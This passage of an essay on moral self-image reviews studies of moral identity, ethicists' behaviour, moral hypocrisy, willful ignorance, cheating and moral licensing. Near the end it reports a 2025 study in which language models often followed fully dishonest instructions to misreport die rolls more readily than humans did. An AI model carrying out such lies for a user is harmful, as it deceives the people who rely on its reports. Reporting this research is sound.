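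The prisoners' claim to be law-abiding may be less brazen than it sounds. Pacific Standard's reporter suggested that they might think everyone is a crook, and a later study gives this some support. In *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020) questioned 85 men in two British prisons, mostly sex offenders, and 67 men from the surrounding community. At least half of the prisoners believed that most of the population had committed violent crimes, and at least half believed the same about sexual crimes and about drug crimes. Among the community men, the proportions were 27%, 9% and 30%. A prisoner who believes this can consistently say that he is as law-abiding as other people, though he would be wrong about how many of them have committed crimes. The 2014 study involved different prisoners, so we can't be sure that they thought the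 same way.

Taylor and colleagues also asked the men to name their worst trait and compare themselves with others on it. Prisoners rated themselves equal to the average member of the community, which the researchers suspect is too generous. But the community men also rated themselves as about average on their worst trait. And one of the traits prisoners named most often was a lack of self-confidence, where it isn't obvious that prisoners must be worse than other people.

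### People who think badly of themselves

Averages can hide a minority who think they are bad. Excessive guilt is one of the symptoms used to diagnose depression, and a patient may feel wicked for no reason that others can see. Surveys of students and online workers would pick up few such people. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, pooled 299 samples with 126,916 people and found that those with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to be better adjusted, on measures that included life satisfaction and depression. So depressed people probably flatter themselves less. This doesn't show that they think they are immoral, since a person can have a good opinion of their own character without exaggerating.

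People with lower self-esteem tend to describe their own morality less favourably, but Tappin and McKay found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.34). Self-esteem was unrelated to the unjustified part of people's sense of moral superiority (r = −0.02), though it did correlate with the equivalent measures for competence (r = 0.30) and sociability (r = 0.25). People with low self-esteem therefore seem about as prone as anyone else to unjustified moral superiority.

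The better-than-average effect is smaller among East Asians than among European-Americans, especially for individualistic traits, according to Zell and colleagues. Honesty and loyalty are arguably not individualistic, so the difference may be smaller for moral traits. Tappin and McKay cite earlier surveys in which people put moral traits high in their descriptions of themselves. One covered almost 188,000 people in 11 European countries, another of similar size covered 54 countries, and a third compared six cultures. This suggests that a favourable moral self-image is more widespread than the habit of claiming to be better than others. Still, someone can think honesty is their best quality without thinking they are honest enough. The threshold method would settle that, but Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals*, notes that Vaz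 and colleagues worked mainly in Western, industrialised countries and asked about a limited set of everyday behaviours. We don't yet know whether people in Japan or Nigeria also place themselves above their own moral threshold.

### Answers meant to impress

People might also know they are worse than they say but want to look good to the researcher. The prisoners in the 2014 study answered anonymously and in relative privacy, so they had little to gain by lying, although a man who hopes for parole may not believe a promise of anonymity. Tappin and McKay's participants rated themselves less sociable than the average person, at 4.31 against 4.99 for the average person. People trying to make a good impression would presumably have claimed to be sociable too. Still, it is easier to admit to being shy than to being a liar, and the more desirable a moral trait was, the more of it people claimed.

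Ratings by friends and relatives can help check self-ratings, and for personality in general the two correlate moderately to strongly. But the correlation would be just as high if everyone added a point to their own score, so it cannot rule out that everyone overrates themselves. Some of the favourable self-image is probably meant to impress others, but it would be surprising if all of it were, because it appears in answers to several kinds of question and even among prisoners answering anonymously.

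### Good people and right acts

This evidence supports one of the three meanings of "people believe they act for good", the one about persons. Most people, at least in the West, think they are good people, but they do not necessarily think everything they do is right. The Americans who put themselves above the moral threshold also said they did the bad things on the list about a quarter of the time. To be above the threshold, they only had to do these things less often than they thought a person could and still be moral.

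The prisoners in the 2020 study distinguished more sharply between what they had done and what kind of person they were. More of them admitted their guilt than denied it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the moral wrongness of their crime 5.86 on average, about the same as they rated the same crime committed by someone else. But they thought their own crime was less typical of their behaviour than the average prisoner's crime was of his. In this they resemble the father who smashed his daughter's toy, knew it was wrong, and still thought he was a decent man.

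The evidence supports the second half of premise 1 for most people, with an unknown number of exceptions. It doesn't bear on the guise of the good, because nobody asked these people what good they saw in their actions. If people can think well of themselves while admitting that they do wrong, their self-image may be a poor guide to how they behave.

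## Whether a good moral self-image predicts good conduct

Even if nearly everyone overrates their own morality, the people with the highest opinion of themselves may still behave better than the rest.

Psychologists have mostly studied *moral identity*, which is how much being good matters to a person, rather than moral self-image, which is how good a person thinks they are. The woman who kept her father's library together thought she was selfish, and may have minded that a great deal. A landlord may be sure that he is honest but rarely think about honesty. We might expect moral identity to be the better predictor of good conduct, because caring about being good gives people a reason to make an effort that mere satisfaction with themselves does not.

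### The standard questionnaire

Most studies of moral identity use a questionnaire from *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (Aquino and Reed, 2002). Aquino and Reed asked 228 business students to list the traits of a moral person, and kept the nine that at least 30% named: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. People who take the questionnaire imagine someone with these traits, either themselves or somebody else, and then rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5.

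Five of the statements, such as "I strongly desire to have these characteristics," measure *internalization*, or how central the traits are to a person's idea of who they are. The other five measure *symbolization*, or how far people display the traits through their clothes, hobbies, reading and membership of organizations.

The questionnaire doesn't completely separate moral identity from self-image. Another internalization statement is "Being someone who has these characteristics is an important part of who I am", and a person who thinks he lacks the traits can hardly agree with that, even if he wants them very much. Nearly everyone also scores high on internalization, so in practice the scale mostly separates people who agree from people who agree strongly. When Aquino and Reed sent the questionnaire to former business students, the 347 who answered averaged 4.6 out of 5 on internalization,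 compared with 3.1 on symbolization. Bock and Tufte (2023) complain that such questionnaires offer people only moral traits to describe themselves with, and that most people will claim more of these traits than they have.

### Moral identity and behaviour

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.25). The correlation was about the same for helping people, refraining from harm and keeping to ethical standards at work.

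Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so differences in moral identity go with about 5% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow bell curves, the share of people above the median on moral identity who are also above the median on behaviour is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which comes to 57% when r is 0.22. If the two had nothing to do with each other, it would be 50%. The same formula covers an employer who always hires whichever of two applicants has the stronger moral identity. About 57% of the time, the employer gets the one who behaves better. That is a small advantage, but Hertz and Krettenauer found that other psychological predictors of moral behaviour, such as moral judgement and moral emotions, do no better.

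More than half of the results came from studies that also relied on people's own accounts of how they behaved. Someone who exaggerates on one questionnaire will probably exaggerate on the other, and that would produce a correlation even if people with a better moral self-image behaved no better than others. Exaggeration seems to have had only a modest effect. The correlation was 0.25 in studies that used only self-reports, and 0.21 in those where other people reported the behaviour or researchers observed it. For observed behaviour alone, it was 0.17. Exaggeration may explain part of that drop, but so may the fact that researchers usually observe a person only once in an experiment, when mood and chance matter more.

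The correlation was smallest, at 0.11, in studies that reminded people of their moral identity before testing them, or that measured it indirectly through reaction times. This is a little discouraging, because a reminder should have some effect if caring about morality makes people behave well. But thinking about honesty for a few minutes is a weak substitute for having cared about it for twenty years. Causation could also run the other way, since people who often help others may conclude that helping matters to them.

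Later studies of observed behaviour agree with the meta-analysis. In *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, Crone and Levy (2018) ran four online studies with 921 Americans to test whether people who believe in free will behave better, and found that they don't. Participants also completed Aquino and Reed's questionnaire, and those with higher internalization scores were more generous (r = 0.17). In one study, participants could give some or all of a ten-cent bonus to the American Red Cross, and 48% gave nothing. In the other three, they divided money between themselves and a charity of their choice. Two of these three studies offered larger sums but paid only one participant, drawn at random.

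In the same three studies, people also rolled a die in private and reported the number, which set the size of another bonus. Crone and Levy could not identify individual liars, but they could check whether some kinds of people reported more profitable rolls than chance would explain. People with higher internalization scores reported less profitable rolls (r = −0.16). Luck accounts for much of the variation in reported rolls, so the correlation with actual cheating may well be stronger.

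This is fairly good evidence that moral identity is more than a wish to look good. People could lie about the die without being caught, and those who said they cared about honesty still lied less. Symbolization, which is closer to a wish to look good, had weaker correlations with generosity (0.09) and with cheating (−0.07, which could be chance). *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* describes another experiment in which people with a stronger moral identity were less inclined to keep money unethically. In *Moral Identity as Moral Ideal Self*, 510 adolescents described the moral person they would ideally be, and their parents rated their behaviour. Parents rated those with stronger moral ideals as more altruistic and less aggressive, even after the researchers allowed for internalization.

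Researchers still rely on Hertz and Krettenauer's figure to claim that moral identity predicts behaviour, as in *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure*. In *Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being*, Goering, Espinoza and colleagues (2024) pooled 27 studies and found that moral identity had a correlation of 0.27 with well-being and 0.25 with self-esteem. A person's moral identity score therefore predicts how content they are about as well as it predicts how they treat other people.

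### Self-ratings and the people who know us

None of this directly tests moral self-image. Researchers have done that by comparing people's ratings of their own morality with ratings by their friends and relatives. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (Sun and Goodwin, 2020), 800 people rated their own traits and were also rated by 958 people who knew them well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discussed the results in *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019). For general morality, which included statements such as "being a person of strong moral character", the correlation between self-ratings and other people's ratings was 0.15 in one sample and 0.10 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. For most non-moral traits, such as energy or curiosity, it was between 0.5 and 0.7.

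The friends and relatives rated people's morality higher than people rated their own, with averages of about 4.5 and 4.0 out of 5. The participants had chosen who would rate them, and probably avoided people who disliked them. Ratings so close to the top of the scale leave little room for differences between people, which lowers the correlation whether or not people know themselves.

In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues found more agreement. They had 173 students and townspeople in North Carolina rate themselves on 41 statements, such as "Tells the truth" and "Treats everyone in a similar way". One to seven friends, relatives or colleagues rated each participant on the same statements.

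| What people rated | Self with another person (r) | Two other people with each other (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Compassion | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Temperance | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Moral concern | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| General morality | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| All 41 statements | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The figures don't fit very well with one natural way to reconcile the two studies, which is that people know how they stand on specific traits but not how good they are in general. In Helzer and colleagues' study, the overall score had more agreement than every specific trait except temperance, meaning self-control. Compassion had the least agreement there, but it was among the moral traits with the most agreement in Sun and Goodwin's data. The studies also may not be far apart on general morality. The confidence interval around Helzer and colleagues' 0.26 runs from 0.15 to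 0.37, and its lower end matches the higher of Sun and Goodwin's two results.

Differences in who was studied and how many questions they answered probably explain more. Sun and Goodwin recruited psychology students. Helzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 for the overall score among townspeople, but only 0.23 among students. The students' friends and parents hardly agreed with one another (0.08). Parents may attribute a student's selfishness to youth, and friends from home may remember a rather different person from the one college friends know. An average over 41 statements is also steadier than an answer to one or two, because careless answers partly cancel out.

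Low agreement between people's ratings of themselves and a friend's ratings of them is weaker evidence of self-ignorance than it looks. Suppose that each set of ratings has a correlation of 0.5 with how good people really are, and that their errors are unrelated. The two sets would then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On those assumptions, Helzer and colleagues' result for general morality is what we would see if people knew themselves moderately well and their friends knew them equally well. If the two sets were still equally accurate and their errors unrelated, a correlation of 0.10 between them would mean that each had a correlation of about 0.32 with how good people really are.

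But the mistakes may well be related. A man who often talks about his own generosity may convince both himself and his friends that he is generous. Helzer and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because people agreed least about the most desirable traits, which people have most reason to advertise. They also checked whether informants were just rating people they liked too kindly. After they controlled for how much informants liked the person, the overall correlation was 0.36.

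In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024) studied two samples with 458 people in total. They used a statistical model to divide ratings of a person's morality into what the person and others agreed on, what only the person believed, and what only the others believed. (They call the part that only the person believed "Moral Identity", a different use of the term from Aquino and Reed's.) People who were considered moral by both themselves and others donated more money in a laboratory game and were more respected. People who rated themselves as more moral than others rated them gave more weight to a range of moral concerns when asked about their values. The paper does not list generosity in the game among the things associated with this higher self-rating.

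So a good moral self-image seems to be some evidence of good conduct when other people agree with it. But Pringle and colleagues also found that most of what people believe about someone's morality is specific to the person judging, and that general positivity strongly influences these beliefs.

When Sun and Goodwin's participants chose from 21 goals for changing themselves, only 3% put general moral improvement in their top three, and those who rated themselves more moral gave it even lower priority. This can be consistent with the very high scores on Aquino and Reed's questionnaire, because people can care about being honest and think they are already honest enough.

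### Listening in on daily life

People can have illusions about their own conduct that their friends share, so audio recordings are a more independent check than friends' reports. For the doctoral dissertation *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, Bollich (2016) had 216 students report how often they did things such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. Up to five people who knew each student, 982 in all, reported on the same behaviours. The students then wore a small audio recorder for several days, and trained assistants counted the behaviours in the recordings. The students' and peers' reports agreed moderately well with each other, but neither agreed much with the recordings.

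This result is the most serious challenge to treating agreement between friends as a sign of accuracy, but it has limits. A few days may not be typical of a person's life, and a recorder misses much of what people do for each other, such as sitting quietly with a grieving friend or paying a stranger's bill online. Serious wrongs are also too rare to turn up in a few days of student conversation. Bollich's result shows that people are poor judges of how often they say thank you, which isn't enough to conclude that they don't know whether they are kind.

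Forgetting may explain some of the mistakes people make about their own character, but they may also misjudge how kind they are being in the moment, when forgetting can explain little of the error. In *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, Sun and Vazire (2019) asked 248 people four times a day for a week what they were like at that time. Observers judged the same moments using audio from recorders the participants wore. People could tell when they were being more outgoing or more conscientious than usual, but the evidence that they could tell when they were being more agreeable was weaker. Agreeableness, which includes being kind and considerate, is the closest of these traits to morality. People may know that they meant a remark kindly and not notice how it sounded.

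### Ethics professors

Professors of ethics think about right and wrong for a living and readily state their standards. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The survey covered eight matters: paying to belong to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating organs and blood, answering students' e-mails, giving to charity, and answering surveys honestly. Respondents first said how good or bad various kinds of conduct were and then described their own conduct, which the researchers could check on some matters.

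The ethicists held somewhat stricter standards than the others. But in a manuscript about the same survey, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust report that the ethicists did not behave significantly better on any of the issues. Eating meat is the clearest case. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at dinner the evening before.

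In their overview, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the attitudes they express. The link between ethicists' stated standards and their behaviour was stronger than in the other groups for voting and weaker for charity.

Schwitzgebel and Rust compared the professors' self-reports with their conduct by sending them e-mails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, ethicists answered 62% of the e-mails and professors outside philosophy answered 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student e-mails answered 64.3%. Some messages may have gone to spam folders or seemed to need no answer, so the professors' claims may have been more accurate for e-mails from their real students.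 But those who claimed a nearly perfect record replied only slightly more often than the average for either group. Miller (2013), in *Ethicists' behavior not more moral, study finds*, adds that ethicists were no more likely than their colleagues to live up to the values they professed.

Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a later replication in which Philipp Schönegger and a colleague put similar questions to 417 professors in German-speaking countries. By their own account, the ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, except that they ate less meat. The American result on meat may therefore partly reflect when or where the study was done. The replication relied on self-reports, and the e-mails show that what professors say about themselves can differ greatly from what they do.

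These results weaken premise 2, that people's conduct is evidence of what they take to be good. Someone who watched the American professors eat dinner could not have worked out which department most often thought that eating meat was wrong. The results don't show that thinking about ethics is useless, because ethicists might have behaved worse in another career, or might do more good in ways that the survey didn't ask about.

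### Measuring a person's goodness

The studies described so far compared self-image or moral identity with stand-ins for goodness, such as a donation, a friend's opinion or an answered e-mail. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) consider what it would take to build a "moralometer", a test that could accurately rank people by their overall goodness. They think it would be much harder to build than a test of most other psychological traits.

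If the test asked "How moral are you?" on a scale from 0 to 100 without defining "moral", people would answer different questions. If a man thinks morality is mostly about loyalty to his family and his friend thinks it is mostly about honesty, they can give him very different ratings without either being wrong about how he behaves. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement that Sun and Goodwin found, but probably not all of it, since people also agreed poorly about honesty, which has less room for different definitions.

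Researchers could instead choose the criteria themselves, for example by combining how much meat people eat, how much they pollute and how much they give to charity. Everyone would then face the same test, but the researchers may choose the wrong criteria, and the moral significance of an act can depend on a person's circumstances. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the example of someone who keeps a $100 windfall because their children need dental work. Crone and Levy's participants did small tasks online for little pay. Some of those who kept the ten cents may have needed money more than the others did, and the test would count them as less generous.

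Even with the right criteria, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Benjamin Rush refused large fees and risked his life for his patients, but he also bled them. Someone who judges by consequences would give most weight to the bleeding, while someone who judges by character might give more to his courage. There may be no common unit for adding these up. Goodness may not even be a single trait. Sun and Schwitzgebel compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarizes income, education and occupation without causing any of them. In Helzer and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves high on one moral trait tended to rate themselves high on the others, but that could be because some people like themselves more.

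Sun and Schwitzgebel think these difficulties are less severe for particular traits such as honesty and compassion, and even less so for particular kinds of behaviour. Findings about particular behaviours include evidence both for and against a link between moral self-image and conduct. People who say that moral traits matter to them give a little more to charity and cheat a little less, but professors who say they answer nearly every student's e-mail are often mistaken. Neither finding depends on a theory of what makes a person good.

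The 0.22 is an average over many kinds of behaviour that researchers chose to count as moral, so it does not show that people who care about morality are better people overall. Schwitzgebel suspects that self-ratings of morality have almost nothing to do with how moral people are, but he admits that without a "moralometer" to measure people's actual morality, it is hard to know how accurate the ratings are. A person's good opinion of their own morality is weak evidence of how they will behave on a given occasion, and nobody yet knows how well it reflects how moral they are overall.

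## How people act badly and still think well of themselves

People who think highly of their own morality behave only a little better than others, so many of them must sometimes do wrong without thinking less of themselves. Psychologists and economists have studied how people do this by giving them chances to commit small wrongs in the laboratory. These wrongs cost a stranger a few dollars at most, and people may need other ways to live with having done serious harm.

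### Flipping a coin

Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, asked people to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task came with a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull and had no prize. *In a Very Different Voice*, which Batson and his colleagues published in 1997, describes three versions of the experiment. In the first, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 people gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

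In the second version, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 people did so, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin produces nine or more wins in ten flips only about 1% of the time, so some of the flippers almost certainly lost and took the better task anyway. In the third version, people could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and were more likely to accept the assignment when it favoured them.

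Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, calls the motive behind this "moral hypocrisy" and defines its goal as appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. He thinks people must also deceive themselves to reach that goal fully. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways of doing so. People could misperceive what they did as moral, for example by deciding after the flip that heads had been in their favor all along, or they could avoid comparing what they did with their standards. The evidence supported the second explanation. When participants made the decision in front of a mirror, which tends to prompt that comparison, those who flipped the coin ended up with the dull task about half the time.

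People who flipped the coin and took the better task also rated their action as more moral than people who took it without flipping. Some of them had won the flip honestly and could reasonably feel good about it, which might have raised the average. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this explanation in *Moral hypocrisy* and found no support for it. People who ignored the result of the flip apparently still took some credit for flipping.

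Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues doubt that these people fool themselves. In *Moral hypocrisy*, they describe three studies in which a total of 256 people played games about dividing money. In one study, people were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. In the other two, the hypocrites tended to value conformity, which suggests that they wanted to look moral to others.

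Someone who picks up a coin intending to fudge the result is not deceiving themselves at that moment, though they may be by the time they rate their own morality. Other people may flip the coin hoping to win fairly and look for an excuse only when they lose. But if everyone who flipped the coin started with that hope, they should also have accepted a coin they could not fudge.

Sie (2015), a philosopher, thinks Batson's findings show that people care so much about morality that they may deceive themselves about their motives or misjudge what the situation requires of them. This seems right about some of the people who flipped the coin, because a person with no interest in being moral has little reason to flip a coin in private. It fits the first experiment less well, because most people there took the better task without pretending to be fair, and hardly anyone said afterwards that this was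 moral.

### Choosing not to know

The coin let people do something that looked fair. People can also avoid finding out that they are being unfair. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had one person choose how much money they and an anonymous stranger would receive. In the basic version, option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B paid each $5. Fourteen of 19 choosers (74%) picked B.

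In a second version, choosers still saw their own payments, but a computer had picked the stranger's payments at random from two equally likely arrangements.

| Option | Chooser gets | Stranger gets, arrangement 1 | Stranger gets, arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Under arrangement 2, option A is better for both people, so nobody has to choose between money and fairness. Choosers could click a button, at no cost, to learn which arrangement was in force, but 14 of 32 (44%) did not. Sixteen of the 32 were under arrangement 1, where they faced the same choice as people in the basic version, and only six of those 16 (38%) chose B.

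These groups are small, but later experiments have confirmed the pattern. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind and found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

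Some of the people who don't look must be selfish and would have taken the extra dollar anyway. They cannot account for the drop, since they behave the same way whether or not they know. If looking didn't change how the other 60% behaved, then roughly 39% of those who avoided the information (15.6 divided by 40) would have chosen generously if told. These people will give up money for a stranger when they know the facts, but they don't care enough to find them out.

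Laziness could explain part of this, since clicking takes a little effort and some participants in paid experiments skip whatever they can. Vu and colleagues put more weight on people looking for an excuse to be selfish. In *Combatting willful ignorance*, an article for a general audience, Vu suggests that moralistic appeals may make things worse by threatening people's self-image, and that making the ethical option the default may work better. She adds that researchers still need to test the effect of moral language systematically.

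Chosen ignorance is a problem for premise 2, that conduct is evidence of what people take to be good. An observer who saw only the basic version of Dana's game would conclude that about three-quarters of people value fairness above a dollar. An observer who saw only the second version, and did not know about the button, would conclude that well under half do, even though the same kind of people faced the same choice for the same money.

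### Cheating a little

In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely argued that people want to profit from cheating and also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without having to change that opinion. They called this theory self-concept maintenance. For example, a man who would never report five extra hours of work may report an extra fifteen minutes and call it rounding. They predicted that people would cheat less when reminded of their moral standards.

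They tested the prediction with 229 participants. Some wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to exactly 10. The experimenters promised to pay two participants, drawn at random, $10 for each grid they reported solving. Half the participants tore out the page of grids and kept it, so nobody could check their claims.

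Among people who kept the page, those who had listed books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. People who handed in the page solved about three, whichever list they had written. So it looked as though people cheated by about one grid unless they had been reminded of morality. The temptation was slight, since there were only two winners among 229 people and each extra grid was therefore worth about nine cents on average.

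Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, using materials from the original researchers. The main analysis covered the 19 laboratories that met the entry criteria or had permission to depart from them. People who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). In the original study, they claimed 1.45 fewer. Laboratories with more religious participants did not get significantly different results.

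The replication also found little cheating that a reminder could have prevented. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, and that difference could be chance. The original researchers had found a difference of 1.16, but they compared claims with graded answer sheets. That comparison could overstate cheating, because someone who solved a grid but forgot to circle the numbers would have lost credit only if they handed in the page. When Verschuere and colleagues made the same comparison, claims exceeded graded scores by 0.56 among people who had listed books and by 0.83 among people who had recalled the Commandments, so even on this measure the reminder did not reduce cheating.

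This undermines the best-known evidence for the theory more than the theory itself. If people hardly cheated in these classrooms, the results can't show whether self-image limits cheating. In a University of Amsterdam news item, the replication team called the theory "very appealing" but asked for more replications to establish whether the evidence for it is reliable.

In 2012, Mazar, Ariely and three colleagues reported another well-known result, that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included a field experiment in which customers of a car insurer reported how far they had driven. In 2020, all five and two other colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect. In 2021, the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated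 the insurance data. Real mileages cluster around a typical value, but these were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that year.

Larger reviews still support the observation that most people cheat less than they could. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined data from 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people privately observed an outcome, such as a die roll, and earned more for reporting certain results. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. *The Truth About Lies* (2019), by Philipp Gerlach and colleagues, reviewed 565 experiments and found that how much people lie depends on the task, the reward and who gets hurt. It also found substantial evidence of publication bias, so the size of particular effects is uncertain.

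A small average amount of cheating could come from everyone cheating a little, or from ninety honest people and ten shameless liars. The liars would contradict the theory if they still thought themselves honest. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi addressed this in *Lies in Disguise* (2013) by paying people according to the die roll they reported. A five paid the most, a four the next most, and a six nothing. Honest reports would have included about 17% fives and 17% fours, but people reported 35% and 27%. The surplus of fours suggests that some people lied without claiming the highest payment.

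Self-image would explain why they stopped at four, if reporting a four feels less like cheating than reporting a five. But a four also looks less suspicious to the experimenter. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond compared many explanations of honesty in these experiments and concluded that both a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest are needed to explain the results. Mazar, Amir and Ariely's theory doesn't include the second motive.

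### Moral licensing

Moral licensing, which means behaving less well after doing something good, involves the same two motives. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller popularised the idea in 2001. They found that people who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to favour a white or male candidate for a hypothetical job.

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues describe two common explanations for why people may behave worse after a good deed in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. According to the moral credits theory, a good deed raises people's moral self-image above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, so they can lapse and still feel moral. According to the moral credentials theory, the good deed changes how they see the later act. For example, a manager who has just hired a woman can reject the next female candidate and see the decision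 as a judgement about qualifications.

Many of the findings have failed to replicate or have replicated with smaller effects. A multi-laboratory replication of Monin and Miller's result found an effect about one-sixth of the original size. Another early study reported that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good traits. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated that study with two groups of students and then with 940 online participants, and did not find the effect in any of the three.

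Researchers usually report the size of the effect as Hedges' g. This is the difference between the average behaviour of people who did the good deed first and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation within the groups (SD), with a small correction:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (difference between averages)/SD

Here N is the total number of participants. The correction matters only in small experiments. With 40 people, it reduces the result by about 2%. If g is 0.65, then about 68% of the time a random person who has just done a good deed behaves worse than a random person who has not. The figure is 54% for a g of 0.13 and 50% for a g of zero. These figures assume that behaviour in both groups follows bell curves of equal width.

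Two early meta-analyses estimated the moral licensing effect at about 0.3, but they included only experiments whose authors had predicted licensing. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the data in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and got corrected estimates of −0.05 and 0.18, depending on the method. Ferguson and colleagues searched more widely and found 217 usable results, with an average effect of 0.04. Licensing appeared reliably only when the second act was something bad, such as cheating, rather than a failure to do something good (g = 0.25). Correcting for missing studies reduced that figure to about zero.

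A good deed can lead to more good deeds. In experiments, after agreeing to a small request for help, people were more likely to agree to a larger one (g = −0.44, where the minus sign means better behaviour). We wouldn't expect this if people earned moral credit and then spent it.

Ferguson and colleagues also tested the moral credits theory more directly. Its defenders say people avoid bad acts that openly contradict their good deed, because these would make them look like hypocrites. The researchers found licensing for exactly those acts, and none where the theory predicted it. However, the result depended on how they classified the acts. Under a stricter classification, only five experiments tested for hypocrisy, and they showed no clear effect either way.

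In a 2025 meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 people, Amanda Rotella and colleagues found a larger moral licensing effect when participants were observed (g = 0.65) than when they were not (g = 0.13). After correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 and about zero. If licensing worked by raising people's opinion of themselves, a secret good deed should produce it as well as a public one. If it works through reputation, only a deed that others know about should produce it.

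These figures suggest that people relax after a good deed mostly because others now think well of them. But experiments with an observer may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the kind of deed, that could explain the result. Other studies are less consistent. Greene and Low (2014), in *Public integrity, private hypocrisy, and the moral licensing effect*, found licensing only when people imagined committing the second act in private. Ferguson and colleagues also compared experiments that presented the two acts to the same audience with experiments that made the audiences seem unrelated. A reputation earned with one audience should be of little use with another, but they found no significant difference. This was a weak test, though, because many of the experiments in the first group had simply made no effort to separate the audiences.

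### Leaving the lie to a machine

People can also get the benefit of a lie without telling it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported and let some of them delegate the reporting to a machine. One group wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a two. A second group chose example data for the machine to learn from. A third group set a goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

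About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, and only 12% to 16% were when they gave it a goal. To cheat with a rule, a person has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report every two as a six. With a goal, the person can ask for profit and leave the machine to find the means, so they never have to state the lie and may never have to picture it.

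As in the game with the button, people can benefit from a wrong while keeping its details out of sight. Self-image could explain the result, but so, again, could reputation, because researchers can read a written rule as evidence of intent, while a dial setting is easier to excuse. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not offer a setting for profit unless using it was acceptable. Those participants would be mistaken about the rules rather than dishonest.

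In other experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people write plain-language instructions for either a human or a language model. Human agents often refused to cheat even though obeying would have earned them money, so a person who delegates dishonest work to someone else risks a refusal on moral grounds. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released before 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the research, the models were often more likely than humans to follow fully dishonest instructions.

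### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

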